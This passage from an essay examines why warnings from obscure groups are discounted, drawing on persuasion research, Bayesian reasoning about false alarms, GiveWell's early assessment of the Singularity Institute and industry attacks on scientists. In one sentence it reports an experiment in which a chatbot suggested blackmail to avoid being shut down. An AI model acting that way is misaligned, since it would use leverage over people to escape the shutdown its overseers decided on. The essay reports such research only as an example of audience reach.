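Kumkale and Albarracín found larger gains only when the arguments were strong and the reason for doubt was strong enough to cancel their effect at first. It also helped if people learned about the source last and were able and willing to think about the subject. The doomsday group's readers see its name on the cover before they read its arguments, so they are unlikely to meet these conditions.

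The same process can also lead people to believe a false alarm. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warning labels on fake news, uses the sleeper effect to explain why a debunked story can regain influence as people lose track of the label. An unfounded claim about the bacterium could outlast the academy's rebuttal for the same reason.

### Small groups that keep repeating themselves

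The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that people without authority could sometimes change a majority's mind by being consistent, because people who refuse to back down force everyone else to consider whether they might be right.

*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes the 1969 experiment in which Serge Moscovici and two colleagues first tested this idea. Groups of six people judged the colour of slides that were all blue. Two members of each group worked for the experimenters and called every slide green. The other four then called 8.42% of the slides green, compared with 0.25% among people who answered privately, without hearing anyone else. When the two called only two-thirds of the slides green, the figure was 1.25%.

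In a later version of the experiment, a consistent majority of four got people to answer "green" 40% of the time, and a consistent minority of two did so 10% of the time. But when people later sorted a range of colours alone, only those who had faced the minority had shifted the point at which they saw blue turn into green. Moscovici concluded that people go along with a majority in public without changing their minds, whereas a minority makes them look again at the evidence, so they may change their minds in private without openly siding with it.

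His most striking evidence has not held up well. After looking at a coloured slide, people briefly see its complementary colour on a white screen, so someone who really sees a blue slide as green should see a different afterimage. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that a minority could change the afterimage and a majority could not. Butera and colleagues describe two attempts to repeat the result soon afterwards. One found the change with majorities as well as minorities, and the other found it only among participants suspicious of the experiment. Martin (1998), in *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm*, made five more attempts and attributed the change partly to people's judgements drifting gradually over repeated trials.

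The broader finding has better support. A 1994 meta-analysis that Butera and colleagues cite concluded that minorities generally influence private and indirect measures more than what people say openly, though it did not support the claim that majorities influence only public answers. An official might therefore come to share the nonprofit's concern about the bacterium long before she says so in a meeting, and surveys of what officials say would miss the change.

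Other experiments show when persistence fails. Minorities that declared themselves "absolutely" in favour of extreme positions generally won less open agreement than minorities that made some concessions, and in a few studies a dogmatic minority drove people away from its position. In another experiment, participants learned beforehand that the task involved optical illusions, which gave them an easy explanation for anyone who saw things differently. The minority then had no open or private influence. A fringe reputation could have the same effect on a warning, since people who already think a group is made up of cranks can explain the warning without asking whether the group has noticed something.

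The two dissenters in each group also had a guaranteed audience, which most small organisations lack. The four participants had to sit in a room and listen to them on every trial. The nonprofit could repeat its statement for ten years without having an audience like that.

### What a borrowed audience is worth

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has reached far more people through other YouTube channels than through its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in 2026, reports that all the videos on ControlAI's channel together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid a YouTube creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that it sponsored received 1.8 million. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, describes the problem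 as a "massive awareness gap with the public".

The total effect of a message on opinion is the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average change per person. Suppose ControlAI's own videos raised each viewer's estimate of the danger by 5 percentage points, and the paid video raised it by only 2.5 points because its viewers had come for something else. Both figures are invented, since nobody measured the real shifts, and the example treats each view as a different person.

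- ControlAI's own channel: 8,000 × 5 = 40,000 points
- The paid video: 1,600,000 × 2.5 = 4,000,000 points

The paid video is half as persuasive but has 100 times the effect, because its audience is 200 times larger. The small channel would do better only if the paid video moved each viewer by less than 0.025 points. No plausible gain in credibility could make up for that difference in audience, which is the strongest practical argument for this view.

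The calculation assumes that the paid video persuades the borrowed audience. If it instead put viewers off slightly, by half a point each, the total loss would be 800,000 points. Adding up points also treats all viewers as equally important, but a campaign to halt a field trial may depend on a dozen ministers and regulators, and once an organisation has convinced them, reaching another million viewers would help it little.

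The effect of reaching a creator's audience is also hard to separate from the effect of the creator's own reputation. SciShow's viewers may believe a sponsored episode because they trust the programme. Hank Green, its best-known presenter, told the newspaper that he takes a range of views seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI therefore reached his audience even though he had not agreed that the danger was real.

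Another case in the same article comes closer to separating reach from reputation. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, published a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested resorting to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video attracted little interest until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a reference to another detail in the research. It then reached 10 million views, though the channel and the video itself stayed the same. View counts don't show how many viewers believed the video, and a title that attracts a larger audience could make the warning look less serious.

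People may hear a warning and still not treat the danger as urgent. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. This could be because few people have heard the argument, or because people have heard it and were not persuaded.

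### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured how people responded when they did listen to a warning of extinction. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute discussion, after which the audience asked questions.

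About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most did not change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among those who had previously heard only a little about the subject, and by 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

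The people who had heard least changed their answers most, which is roughly what one would expect if unfamiliar warnings mainly lack an audience. But there was no comparison group that heard a different speaker or no speaker, and some people may have given higher answers because they felt the event called for them. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Soares was also assessing the effect of his own talk. Kestin and Soares describe most of these weaknesses themselves.

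Harvard's name was also on the invitation, because its science division and library hosted the event with a bookshop. The survey cannot show how the same audience would have responded to the same talk in a hired hall, without Harvard as a host.

### When an unknown name looks like a fringe one

Unknown outlets did well in Peterson and Allamong's experiments partly because they looked ordinary. They had names like *Texas Business Daily* and published articles in standard newspaper style. Peterson and Allamong contrast their results with earlier research in which people distrusted unfamiliar sites with names such as angrypatriotmovement.com. Readers had probably never heard of that site either, but they could guess its politics from its name. A nonprofit called the Institute for Soil Safety can expect a more neutral hearing than the same staff would get under the name Stop the Famine Bacterium.

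The articles and adverts in these experiments also made familiar kinds of claims, such as that taxes were too high or that a candidate was unfit for office. None made the kind of startling claim that can itself reduce an unknown sender's credibility. Cyberattacks were the closest subject to a technological catastrophe, and most Americans already knew that they happen.

None of this helps the doomsday group, which people already know and distrust. The officials in Doberstein's study also knew the think tanks whose work they rated lower, so neither case contradicts the finding that people judge unknown sources neutrally.

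An organisation may lose that neutral hearing once it attracts attention. If the nonprofit's statement reached a million people, reporters would look up its staff and donors, and the company that made the bacterium would have a reason to help the reporters. The advert experiments suggest that an unknown group can lose its advantage at that point.

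## The view that discounting unknown messengers is reasonable

Peterson and Allamong's readers believed unknown outlets about as readily as familiar newspapers. Some people think this is a bad habit, harmless for an article about state taxes but not for a claim that civilisation could end. They argue that someone who cannot judge an argument should rely on who vouches for it. Many alarms are false, so a warning that nobody vouches for is probably false. On this view, the nonprofit's twelve specialists should expect people to doubt their statement about the soil bacterium, even if it is correct, because readers cannot tell them apart from the many small groups that are wrong.

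This view concerns what people ought to believe, so experiments on what they do believe cannot settle it. Most of the case for it comes from philosophy and probability theory.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can be justified in trusting one of two experts who contradict each other. Suppose the company's chief microbiologist says the bacterium will die out after each harvest, and the nonprofit's director says it will spread for ever. Some philosophers hold that anyone's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it. Goldman replies that this is no help when two speakers disagree, because the hearer can't believe both. He suggests five kinds of evidence that a novice could use instead:

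- **The experts' arguments.** Most of the steps are beyond the novice, but she may notice that the director answers every objection while the microbiologist leaves the director's objections unanswered. She can reasonably infer that the director knows more, though a practised debater can give the same impression.
- **Agreement from other experts.**
- **Appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them**, including degrees and professional posts.
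- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
- **Track records.** Hardly anyone can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but on the day anyone in the right place will see whether it happens. A novice can therefore recognise someone who is repeatedly right without becoming an expert herself.

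Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence he considers. They also help people judge experts who have no record of their own, because a proven expert can train or recommend them.

The nonprofit may have no conflict of interest, since it has no product to sell, but it can offer little other evidence that it is reliable. No one has appraised it, and it has made no earlier predictions to check, whereas the doomsday group has a bad track record.

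Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic about what ordinary people can find out. She proposes judging speakers by their expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", which includes submitting work to peer review and answering criticism instead of repeating refuted claims. She says citizens should then check whether the experts who meet these criteria agree. Anderson applies the criteria to global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily use them.

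A reader who looked up the nonprofit's staff in this way might find that they had published respected research on containing microbes, which would be a reason to take them more seriously even if their organisation was obscure. But she would find no consensus on whether the bacterium could cause a famine, because most microbiologists would never have considered the question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* takes a more pessimistic view than Goldman or Anderson, and questions whether novices who try to settle disputes between experts reliably end up with better-justified beliefs.

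### How likely a warning is to be true

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a source's false alarms should count against its warnings. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 engineered organisms could cause a catastrophe. The academy and a group that nobody has vetted each warn about half of the dangerous organisms. The academy also wrongly warns about 1 in 200 of the safe ones, while the unvetted group wrongly warns about 1 in 10. The table applies these invented figures to 100,000 organisms.

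| | Academy | Unvetted group |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous organisms | 50 | 50 |
| Warnings about the 99,900 safe organisms | About 500 | 9,990 |
| All warnings | About 550 | 10,040 |
| Chance that a given warning is true | About 9% | About 0.5% |

The group is as good as the academy at spotting danger, so its warnings are less credible only because it raises more false alarms. Even the academy's warnings are wrong about ten times in eleven, because real catastrophes are so rare in this example. The group's warning still raises the probability of danger fivefold, from 0.1% to 0.5%.

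The false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 is an average across all the groups that readers cannot tell apart. If the nonprofit were as careful as the academy, and readers knew it, they should give its warning the same 9% probability. The discount therefore reflects what readers don't know about the nonprofit, and anyone who vetted its staff could remove the discount.

Readers should discount a warning even more if they hear only from groups that raise an alarm. Suppose twenty unvetted groups each assess the bacterium independently. At least one will almost certainly call it dangerous if it is, but there is also an 88% chance that at least one will do so if it is safe. News that "a group of scientists" has warned about the bacterium would therefore barely raise the probability of danger above the original 0.1%, unless readers also knew how many groups had found no cause for concern.

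### Why ten endorsers can count as one

Unknown groups often try to overcome this discount by collecting signatures. Goldman gives two examples of why the number of supporters alone is weak evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Likewise, a rumour doesn't become more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

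He uses Bayes's rule to make the point precise. Let H be the claim that the bacterium is dangerous, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The strength of their combined testimony is

P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The first fraction measures how strongly X's belief supports H, and the second measures what Y's belief adds. If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction equals 1 and Y adds nothing. This is true even if Y follows X only 40% of the time.

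Suppose ten biologists sign the nonprofit's statement, and each is twice as likely to conclude that the bacterium is dangerous if it is than if it isn't. If they reached their conclusions independently, their signatures double the odds ten times, which raises the probability of danger from 0.5% to about 84%. If nine of them simply trusted the tenth, the odds double once and the probability rises to about 1%. If all ten took the nonprofit's word for it, the probability stays at 0.5%.

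The endorsers don't all need to run their own experiments. Goldman allows that a second expert's agreement adds something if she has studied the first expert's reasons and looked for flaws the first missed, because she might have rejected the claim. A reader who sees a long list of names should therefore ask how the signatories came to agree. Goldman thinks a small group of reliable, independent experts can outweigh a larger group, and says he would not trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

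### What a small probability can justify

A reader who thinks the nonprofit has a 0.5% chance of being right does not believe its warning, but she may still have reason to investigate it. Suppose the famine would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, and a $10 million inquiry would have a 1 in 10 chance of leading governments to prevent it. The inquiry's expected benefit is 0.5% × 10% × $100 trillion, or $50 billion, which is 5,000 times its cost.

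Suppose that banning the bacterium would certainly prevent the famine, but would cost $1 trillion in lost harvests. At the 0.5% probability justified by the nonprofit's warning, the ban's expected benefit is $500 billion, which is less than its cost. At the 9% justified by the academy's warning, the expected benefit is about $9 trillion. An official could therefore reasonably ban the bacterium if the academy asked her to, but only order an inquiry if the nonprofit did.

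This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a group can make any inquiry look worthwhile by claiming that more is at stake. Some donors to causes such as AI safety have argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity outweighs every other use of their money. Critics call this "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that the chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. A 0.5% chance is not tiny in this sense, but readers have to estimate the probability themselves. With the figures above, the inquiry is worthwhile only if the chance is at least one in a million, and few people can tell whether the chance of a strange danger is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

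### A charity evaluator and the Singularity Institute

Readers kept asking the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute warned that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably destroy humanity unless its designers gave it goals compatible with human values. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, co-founder Holden Karnofsky regretted that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

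Some of the reasons Karnofsky (2012) gave in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* concerned the institute's arguments, and would have applied equally to a famous university making the same arguments. Karnofsky thought that an all-powerful AI with supposedly friendly goals would be more than 90% likely to cause a disaster, even if a hundred outstanding people had checked the design, because nobody could test the theory first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that works out options and shows them to its user, as Google Maps does, instead of an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions. And he expected the institute's idea of friendly goals to be irrelevant to the AI that people eventually built.

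Karnofsky's other reasons concerned the institute itself, and resemble Goldman's evidence about experts. He thought claims with such enormous implications, if well argued, should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views. He saw few achievements that an outsider would recognise, and thought the staff too ready to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning. The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080.

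Although Karnofsky dismissed the institute, he called reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause and suggested that donors who cared about it put money aside for better organisations in future. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, and noted that the institute's most prominent figures rejected it too.

The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or wrong but unanswered in the institute's published work. In the comments under the post, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run it. But he did not accept the argument about tools,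 because he thought the mathematics needed to make a powerful tool safe would be nearly as hard as that needed for an agent. Muehlhauser also said the institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements, which makes their absence weaker evidence against it.

Four years later, Karnofsky was advocating work on AI risk and helping to fund it through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explains that he had originally guessed that relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to argue. A longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, calls the missing endorsements "the most important data point" in his early view of the institute.

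Karnofsky began to doubt this guess after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. He got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the concerns. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though stated more clearly and carefully, and expected AI researchers to ignore or condemn it. Instead, it attracted a lot of favourable attention, including from Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he had made. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had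 imagined did not exist. He concluded that no field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI.

He also changed his mind because the institute became better run and because advances in AI made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. But his main mistake had been to take the experts' silence as a rejection of the warning. Silence counts against a warning only when experts would probably have spoken up if it were right, and most of these experts had never examined this one.

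Karnofsky is not sure that he was unreasonable in 2012. He says new observations changed his mind, rather than the discovery of some fallacy, and he still refuses to bet on ideas he hasn't investigated thoroughly. His case can't show how often such scepticism goes wrong, because it involves only one idea, which he came to accept. To judge the rule he followed, one would also need to count the strange ideas he rightly dismissed.

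### Whether false alarms wear out an audience

Those who favour discounting also worry that people who keep acting on false alarms may stop listening to later warnings, as the villagers did in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

Tornado warnings are a good test of whether false alarms do harm, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns which were false. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Researchers had found little evidence of harm until Simmons and Sutter compared areas with different false alarm rates in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes killed and injured significantly more people where recent local warnings had more often been false, as The Christian Science Monitor reports in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter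 notice*. Those areas could also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a statistical model can only partly allow for that.

Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a controlled experiment that avoids this problem. Participants received overnight temperature forecasts and advice on when to salt roads. For one group, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and for another, 38 of 56 were (68%). The second group trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made decisions that cost them more. The effect was moderate, but the difference in the share of false alarms was small.

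People who lose trust in a forecaster after false alarms are using its track record, as Goldman recommends, and they may be right that the next warning is probably false too. But they can still be wrong not to take shelter. If 75% of tornado warnings are false, there is a 25% chance that the next one is real, which is high enough to justify a few minutes in a shelter. Openness may help people to keep responding, as UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) advises that transparency from agencies can reduce scepticism about both a warning and its source.

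In 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads publicly warned of human extinction, some people who shared their concern feared the warnings had come too early. They thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. If so, the public would see several years of benefits and lesser harms, and would remember the warnings as an embarrassment just as the real danger approached. They therefore wanted campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive. Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would think the warnings foolish. Sceptics of that reply expected people to believe less in the danger the more they benefited from AI without being harmed.

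The tornado research can't settle this dispute, because a warning that AI could one day cause extinction never becomes clearly false unless it includes a date. The doomsday group gave dates, and its predictions failed. If readers can't tell small organisations apart, those failures will also make them trust the nonprofit less, even though it has never raised a false alarm.

### When there are no experts to rely on

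Anderson chose global warming as her example, and climate science is an established field whose members mostly agree. A danger without precedent may have no such field, so someone who asks which experts to trust may get no useful answer, as Karnofsky found with AI. AI researchers have since estimated the danger in surveys, but being good at building a technology does not necessarily make someone good at predicting its effects on civilisation.

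In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that experts judging uncertain questions are not significantly more accurate than novices and have much the same cognitive biases. If he is right, an established body may deserve less deference on an unprecedented threat than its reputation suggests.

Established bodies can also share a bias. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for novices to detect, because the experts they would consult for a second opinion have it too. Researchers might, for instance, exaggerate the strength of their findings to attract funding for their field. If most soil microbiologists depended on grants from companies that sell engineered bacteria, the academy's committee might never examine whether those bacteria could spread.

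The academy's silence should reassure people little. In the earlier figures, it warns about half of the dangerous organisms, so its silence halves the probability that the nonprofit is right, from 0.5% to about 0.25%. If a blind spot meant that it noticed only 1 in 20 dangers of this kind, its silence would barely change that probability.

Defenders of discounting can accept all of this. Neither the absence of experts nor a blind spot at the academy is a reason to think that the nonprofit has the missing expertise or that its estimates are any better. Even if outsiders have sometimes been right when established bodies were wrong, a reader still has to work out which outsider to believe, and for that she needs to know how often each kind of source has raised false alarms. Until she can do this, they would advise her to keep her estimate low and support an inquiry.

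This answer works only if somebody does the inquiry. A commuter who reads the statement on her phone loses nothing by waiting for others to vet it. But if officials, journalists and scientists all wait, nobody will discover whether the nonprofit is one of the careful groups, and its warning will stay at 0.5% however good its evidence is. Karnofsky's first guess about AI lasted for years partly because he assumed that the relevant experts had already looked into it.

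## The view that "fringe" is a label rivals apply

An inquiry into the nonprofit's warning could end the company's field trials of its soil bacterium, so the company has a reason to tell officials that the twelve specialists are extremists whose statement is not worth their time. Some people think many groups come to be seen as fringe in this way. On this view, experts and institutions argue with each other, and with the people whom a warning threatens, over where the range of serious opinion ends, rather than simply noticing that a group is outside it.

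People who hold this view advise officials to ask who called a group fringe and what that person would lose if the warning were true. They advise the nonprofit to expect attacks on its motives and to publish a list of its donors before a rival does.

Historians and sociologists have documented many attempts by parties threatened by a warning to discredit whoever issued it. It is less clear that labels such as "fringe" change what people believe.

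### Anatomists and phrenologists in Edinburgh

Sociologists use the term boundary-work for efforts by scientists and others to mark who counts as a proper authority. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, asked how scientists separate science from other activities in practice, whereas philosophers had long tried to define the difference. He also asked what scientists gain by drawing the line in a particular place.

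One of his cases is a dispute in Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century. Phrenologists believed that the brain consists of separate organs for traits such as benevolence and combativeness, and that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. The public regarded George Combe, their leading advocate in the city, as a legitimate scientist until at least 1820. Edinburgh's anatomists and their allies denied that he was one, saying that his religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement, that his theories were too vague to test, and that he appealed to the public because no expert agreed with him. Combe replied that the experts had already shown contempt for phrenology and so could not judge it fairly. He told his audiences to observe nature for themselves.

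The anatomists won the dispute. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a phrenological section. Gieryn thinks the anatomists had reputations and careers to protect from the phrenologists, who claimed to have the only complete science of man. Combe's theory that religious feeling depends on the size of a brain organ might also have turned the churches against scientists in general.

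Scientists can also describe science differently depending on the rival they are comparing it with. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who campaigned for more public support for research, called science empirical and useful when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science has all of these qualities. But an audience that hears only one comparison cannot tell that the standard would change with a different rival. For example, a critic could dismiss the nonprofit's statement because it lacks field data, then accept the company's reassurances because a computer model supports them.

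### Attacks on scientists who warned of harm

Companies have joined these disputes when scientists' findings threatened their profits. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes campaigns against the science on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. *Merchants of doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2020), an economics paper, summarises several of their examples. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, who had been a consultant to the tobacco industry, accused the climate scientist Ben Santer in *The Wall Street Journal* of altering an international report to deceive the public. Santer had only revised his chapter in response to other scientists' comments. He and 40 colleagues wrote a rebuttal, but the newspaper removed the colleagues' names, so Santer appeared to be defending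 himself alone. Seitz chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that had earlier issued a paper blaming global warming on the sun. No climate scientist wrote the paper and nobody peer-reviewed it, but White House officials invited the institute to present it, and Oreskes and Conway think it stopped the administration's progress towards climate policy.

### How a rigged investigation can stop a policy

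Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon use a signalling model to explain why officials would take notice of a company's attacks on its critics, when they usually know the company has an interest in discrediting them. A signalling model is a mathematical account of what people can infer from each other's actions when some know more than others.

In the bacterium example, the model's three parties are a nonprofit, a minister and a company. The nonprofit knows whether the danger is serious or slight. The minister does not know, and wants rules as strict as the danger justifies. The company wants the weakest rules possible, so nobody believes its assurances. The nonprofit always wants somewhat stricter rules than the minister, and lobbying her costs it money. A moderate nonprofit finds lobbying worthwhile only when the danger is serious, while a radical one lobbies either way. The minister cannot tell whether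 the nonprofit is moderate or radical.

Let q be the chance that the danger is serious before anyone gives a warning, and r the chance that the nonprofit is radical. Once the nonprofit has lobbied her, the minister should put the chance of serious danger at

q / (q + (1 − q) × r)

The company can lower this figure by raising r, which means making the nonprofit look more likely to be radical.

However strict or weak a rule is, the minister's staff also have to draft it and consult on it, which leaves her less time for other work. Because of this burden, there is a level of doubt at which she makes no rule, and the company only has to push her past that point. If making a rule took no time or effort, a doubtful minister would still make a weaker one, and in the model the company would not gain from this kind of attack.

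It can do this by paying for an investigation of the nonprofit and promising to publish the result. In the paper's example, the policymaker initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the group is radical. The investigators will always call a radical group radical, but they will also call a moderate group radical half of the time. The table adds two invented figures: 1 in 10 engineered organisms is a serious danger, and the minister acts only if she puts the chance of serious danger above 40%.

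| | Chance that the nonprofit is radical | Chance of serious danger after its warning | Minister's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 10% | 53% | Acts |
| Investigators say "radical" | 18% | 38% | Does nothing |
| Investigators say "moderate" | 0% | 100% | Acts |

The minister knows that the investigation is biased. A verdict of "radical" raises her estimate of the chance that the nonprofit is radical only from 10% to 18%, because she knew there was a 55% chance of that verdict. But the small increase is enough to stop her acting. Without the investigation, she would act whenever the danger was serious, but with it she acts in only 45% of those cases. The company is taking a risk, because if the investigators clear the nonprofit, she believes its warning completely and makes the strictest rule.

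On average, the minister also gains from the investigation, because she spends less on making rules and, in this example, never acts on a radical group's false alarm. Society may not gain, because the model leaves out the harm a famine would do to everyone else.

### Paying for a second opinion

The promise to publish is hard to believe, since the company would rather suppress a verdict that cleared the nonprofit. The attack on Santer did not come from an inquiry that might have vindicated him. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon therefore describe another method, in which the company funds a think tank to tell the minister that the danger is small.

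If the think tank always said this, she would ignore it. If it were always honest, it would keep quiet when the danger was serious, and she would know she had to act. The company does best when she is unsure whether the think tank is honest. With the figures in the table, the company would want her to believe there is a 60% chance that the think tank is radical. If both the nonprofit and the think tank then lobbied her, she would put the chance of serious danger at 40% and do nothing.

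A think tank can create this uncertainty by employing people with different views. The paper gives the example of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank where one fellow has written in favour of carbon taxes and another has accused climate activists of following a "secular religion". But Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon conclude that a think tank cannot always create as much useful doubt as an investigation.

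In the model, a company gains most from discrediting a group that policymakers trust, because they would otherwise act on its warning. The company that made the bacterium would have little reason to attack the doomsday group, which the minister already ignores, or the nonprofit while hardly anyone had heard of it. Attacks by rivals may therefore explain why officials turn against an organisation that has started to get attention, but are less likely to explain why it was obscure before.

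The model shows that an attack could work even on a minister who reasons perfectly, but it can't show how often such attacks work on real ministers.

### Experiments on the label "conspiracy theory"

Politicians sometimes dismiss accusations by calling them conspiracy theories, and many scholars assumed that this label made people less likely to believe the accusations. Wood (2016) tested this assumption in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, using Americans he recruited online.

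In his first experiment, 150 people rated how likely various claims were on a scale from 1 to 5. Fifteen of the claims were speculative, such as the claim that the government secretly carries out terrorist attacks on its own soil. Another five described real events, including the US government's mind-control experiments on its own citizens. 83 people saw each claim called an "idea", and the other 67 saw it called a "conspiracy theory". The speculative claims averaged 2.46 with either label. The real events averaged 3.34 as conspiracy theories and 3.23 as ideas, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

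People may already have made up their minds about such claims, so Wood invented a scandal for the second experiment. He gave 802 people a news article in which Canada's ruling party denied using public money for its election campaign. The headline referred to either "Conspiracy Theories" or "Corruption Allegations", and the rest of the article was the same. People who saw "Conspiracy Theories" took the accusations about as seriously (4.81 on a scale from 1 to 7) as people who saw "Corruption Allegations" (4.89). The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting even a small effect.

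Wood suggests that films and television may have made conspiracies seem exciting, or that the term "conspiracy theory" may have lost its force because people apply it to ordinary political misconduct. He also thinks the label might harm the reputation of people who believe a theory more than it harms the theory.

Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Is the label 'conspiracy theory' a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, again found no effect of the label on belief, in a study of 170 people. In a second study, of 199 people, those who believed a statement less were more willing to call it a conspiracy theory. Two more studies, of 150 and 151 people, varied how believable the statements were, and people preferred the label for the less believable ones. People therefore seem to use "conspiracy theory" mostly to express a doubt they already have.

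In *Does the Phrase "Conspiracy Theory" Matter?*, Dentith, Husting and Orr (2023) object that other researchers have treated Wood's result as settled. They asked 1,000 American adults to rate one of three randomly assigned statements about President Kennedy's assassination from 0 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). The table shows how many people believed strongly or weakly that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone.

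| Statement | Strong belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|
| Others were involved | 47.8% | 15.5% |
| The "conspiracy theory" that others were involved is justified | 51.4% | 16.5% |
| The unjustified belief that others were involved is just another conspiracy theory | 29.6% | 37.0% |

Adding the words "conspiracy theory" made little difference, as in Wood's experiments. But strong belief was 18 percentage points lower when the statement dismissed the idea as "just another conspiracy theory".

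The drop may have other causes. The dismissive statement calls the belief "unjustified", which could have influenced people by itself. It also reverses the scale, because rating it true counted as disbelief. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would raise measured belief under the first two statements and lower it under the third, even if the label had no effect.

Dentith and colleagues have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on their survey. They point out that a label can silence people without changing what they believe. An official whose colleagues have started calling a warning's supporters cranks, for example, may still believe the warning but stop saying so. Wood's experiments could not have detected this effect, because his participants answered anonymously.

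### From "conspiracy theory" to "doomer"

None of these researchers tested "fringe" or "doomer", a mocking name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. There are reasons to expect both words to do more damage than "conspiracy theory" did.

"Doomer" describes a person, so if Wood is right that labels harm people more than they harm theories, the word could make an organisation less credible even if belief in the danger stayed the same. "Fringe" implies that most experts do not take a claim seriously. A reader who can't judge the claim might reasonably treat that as evidence against it, whereas she would learn little about expert opinion from the label "conspiracy theory". Neither "doomer" nor "fringe" has the glamour that films may have given to conspiracies.

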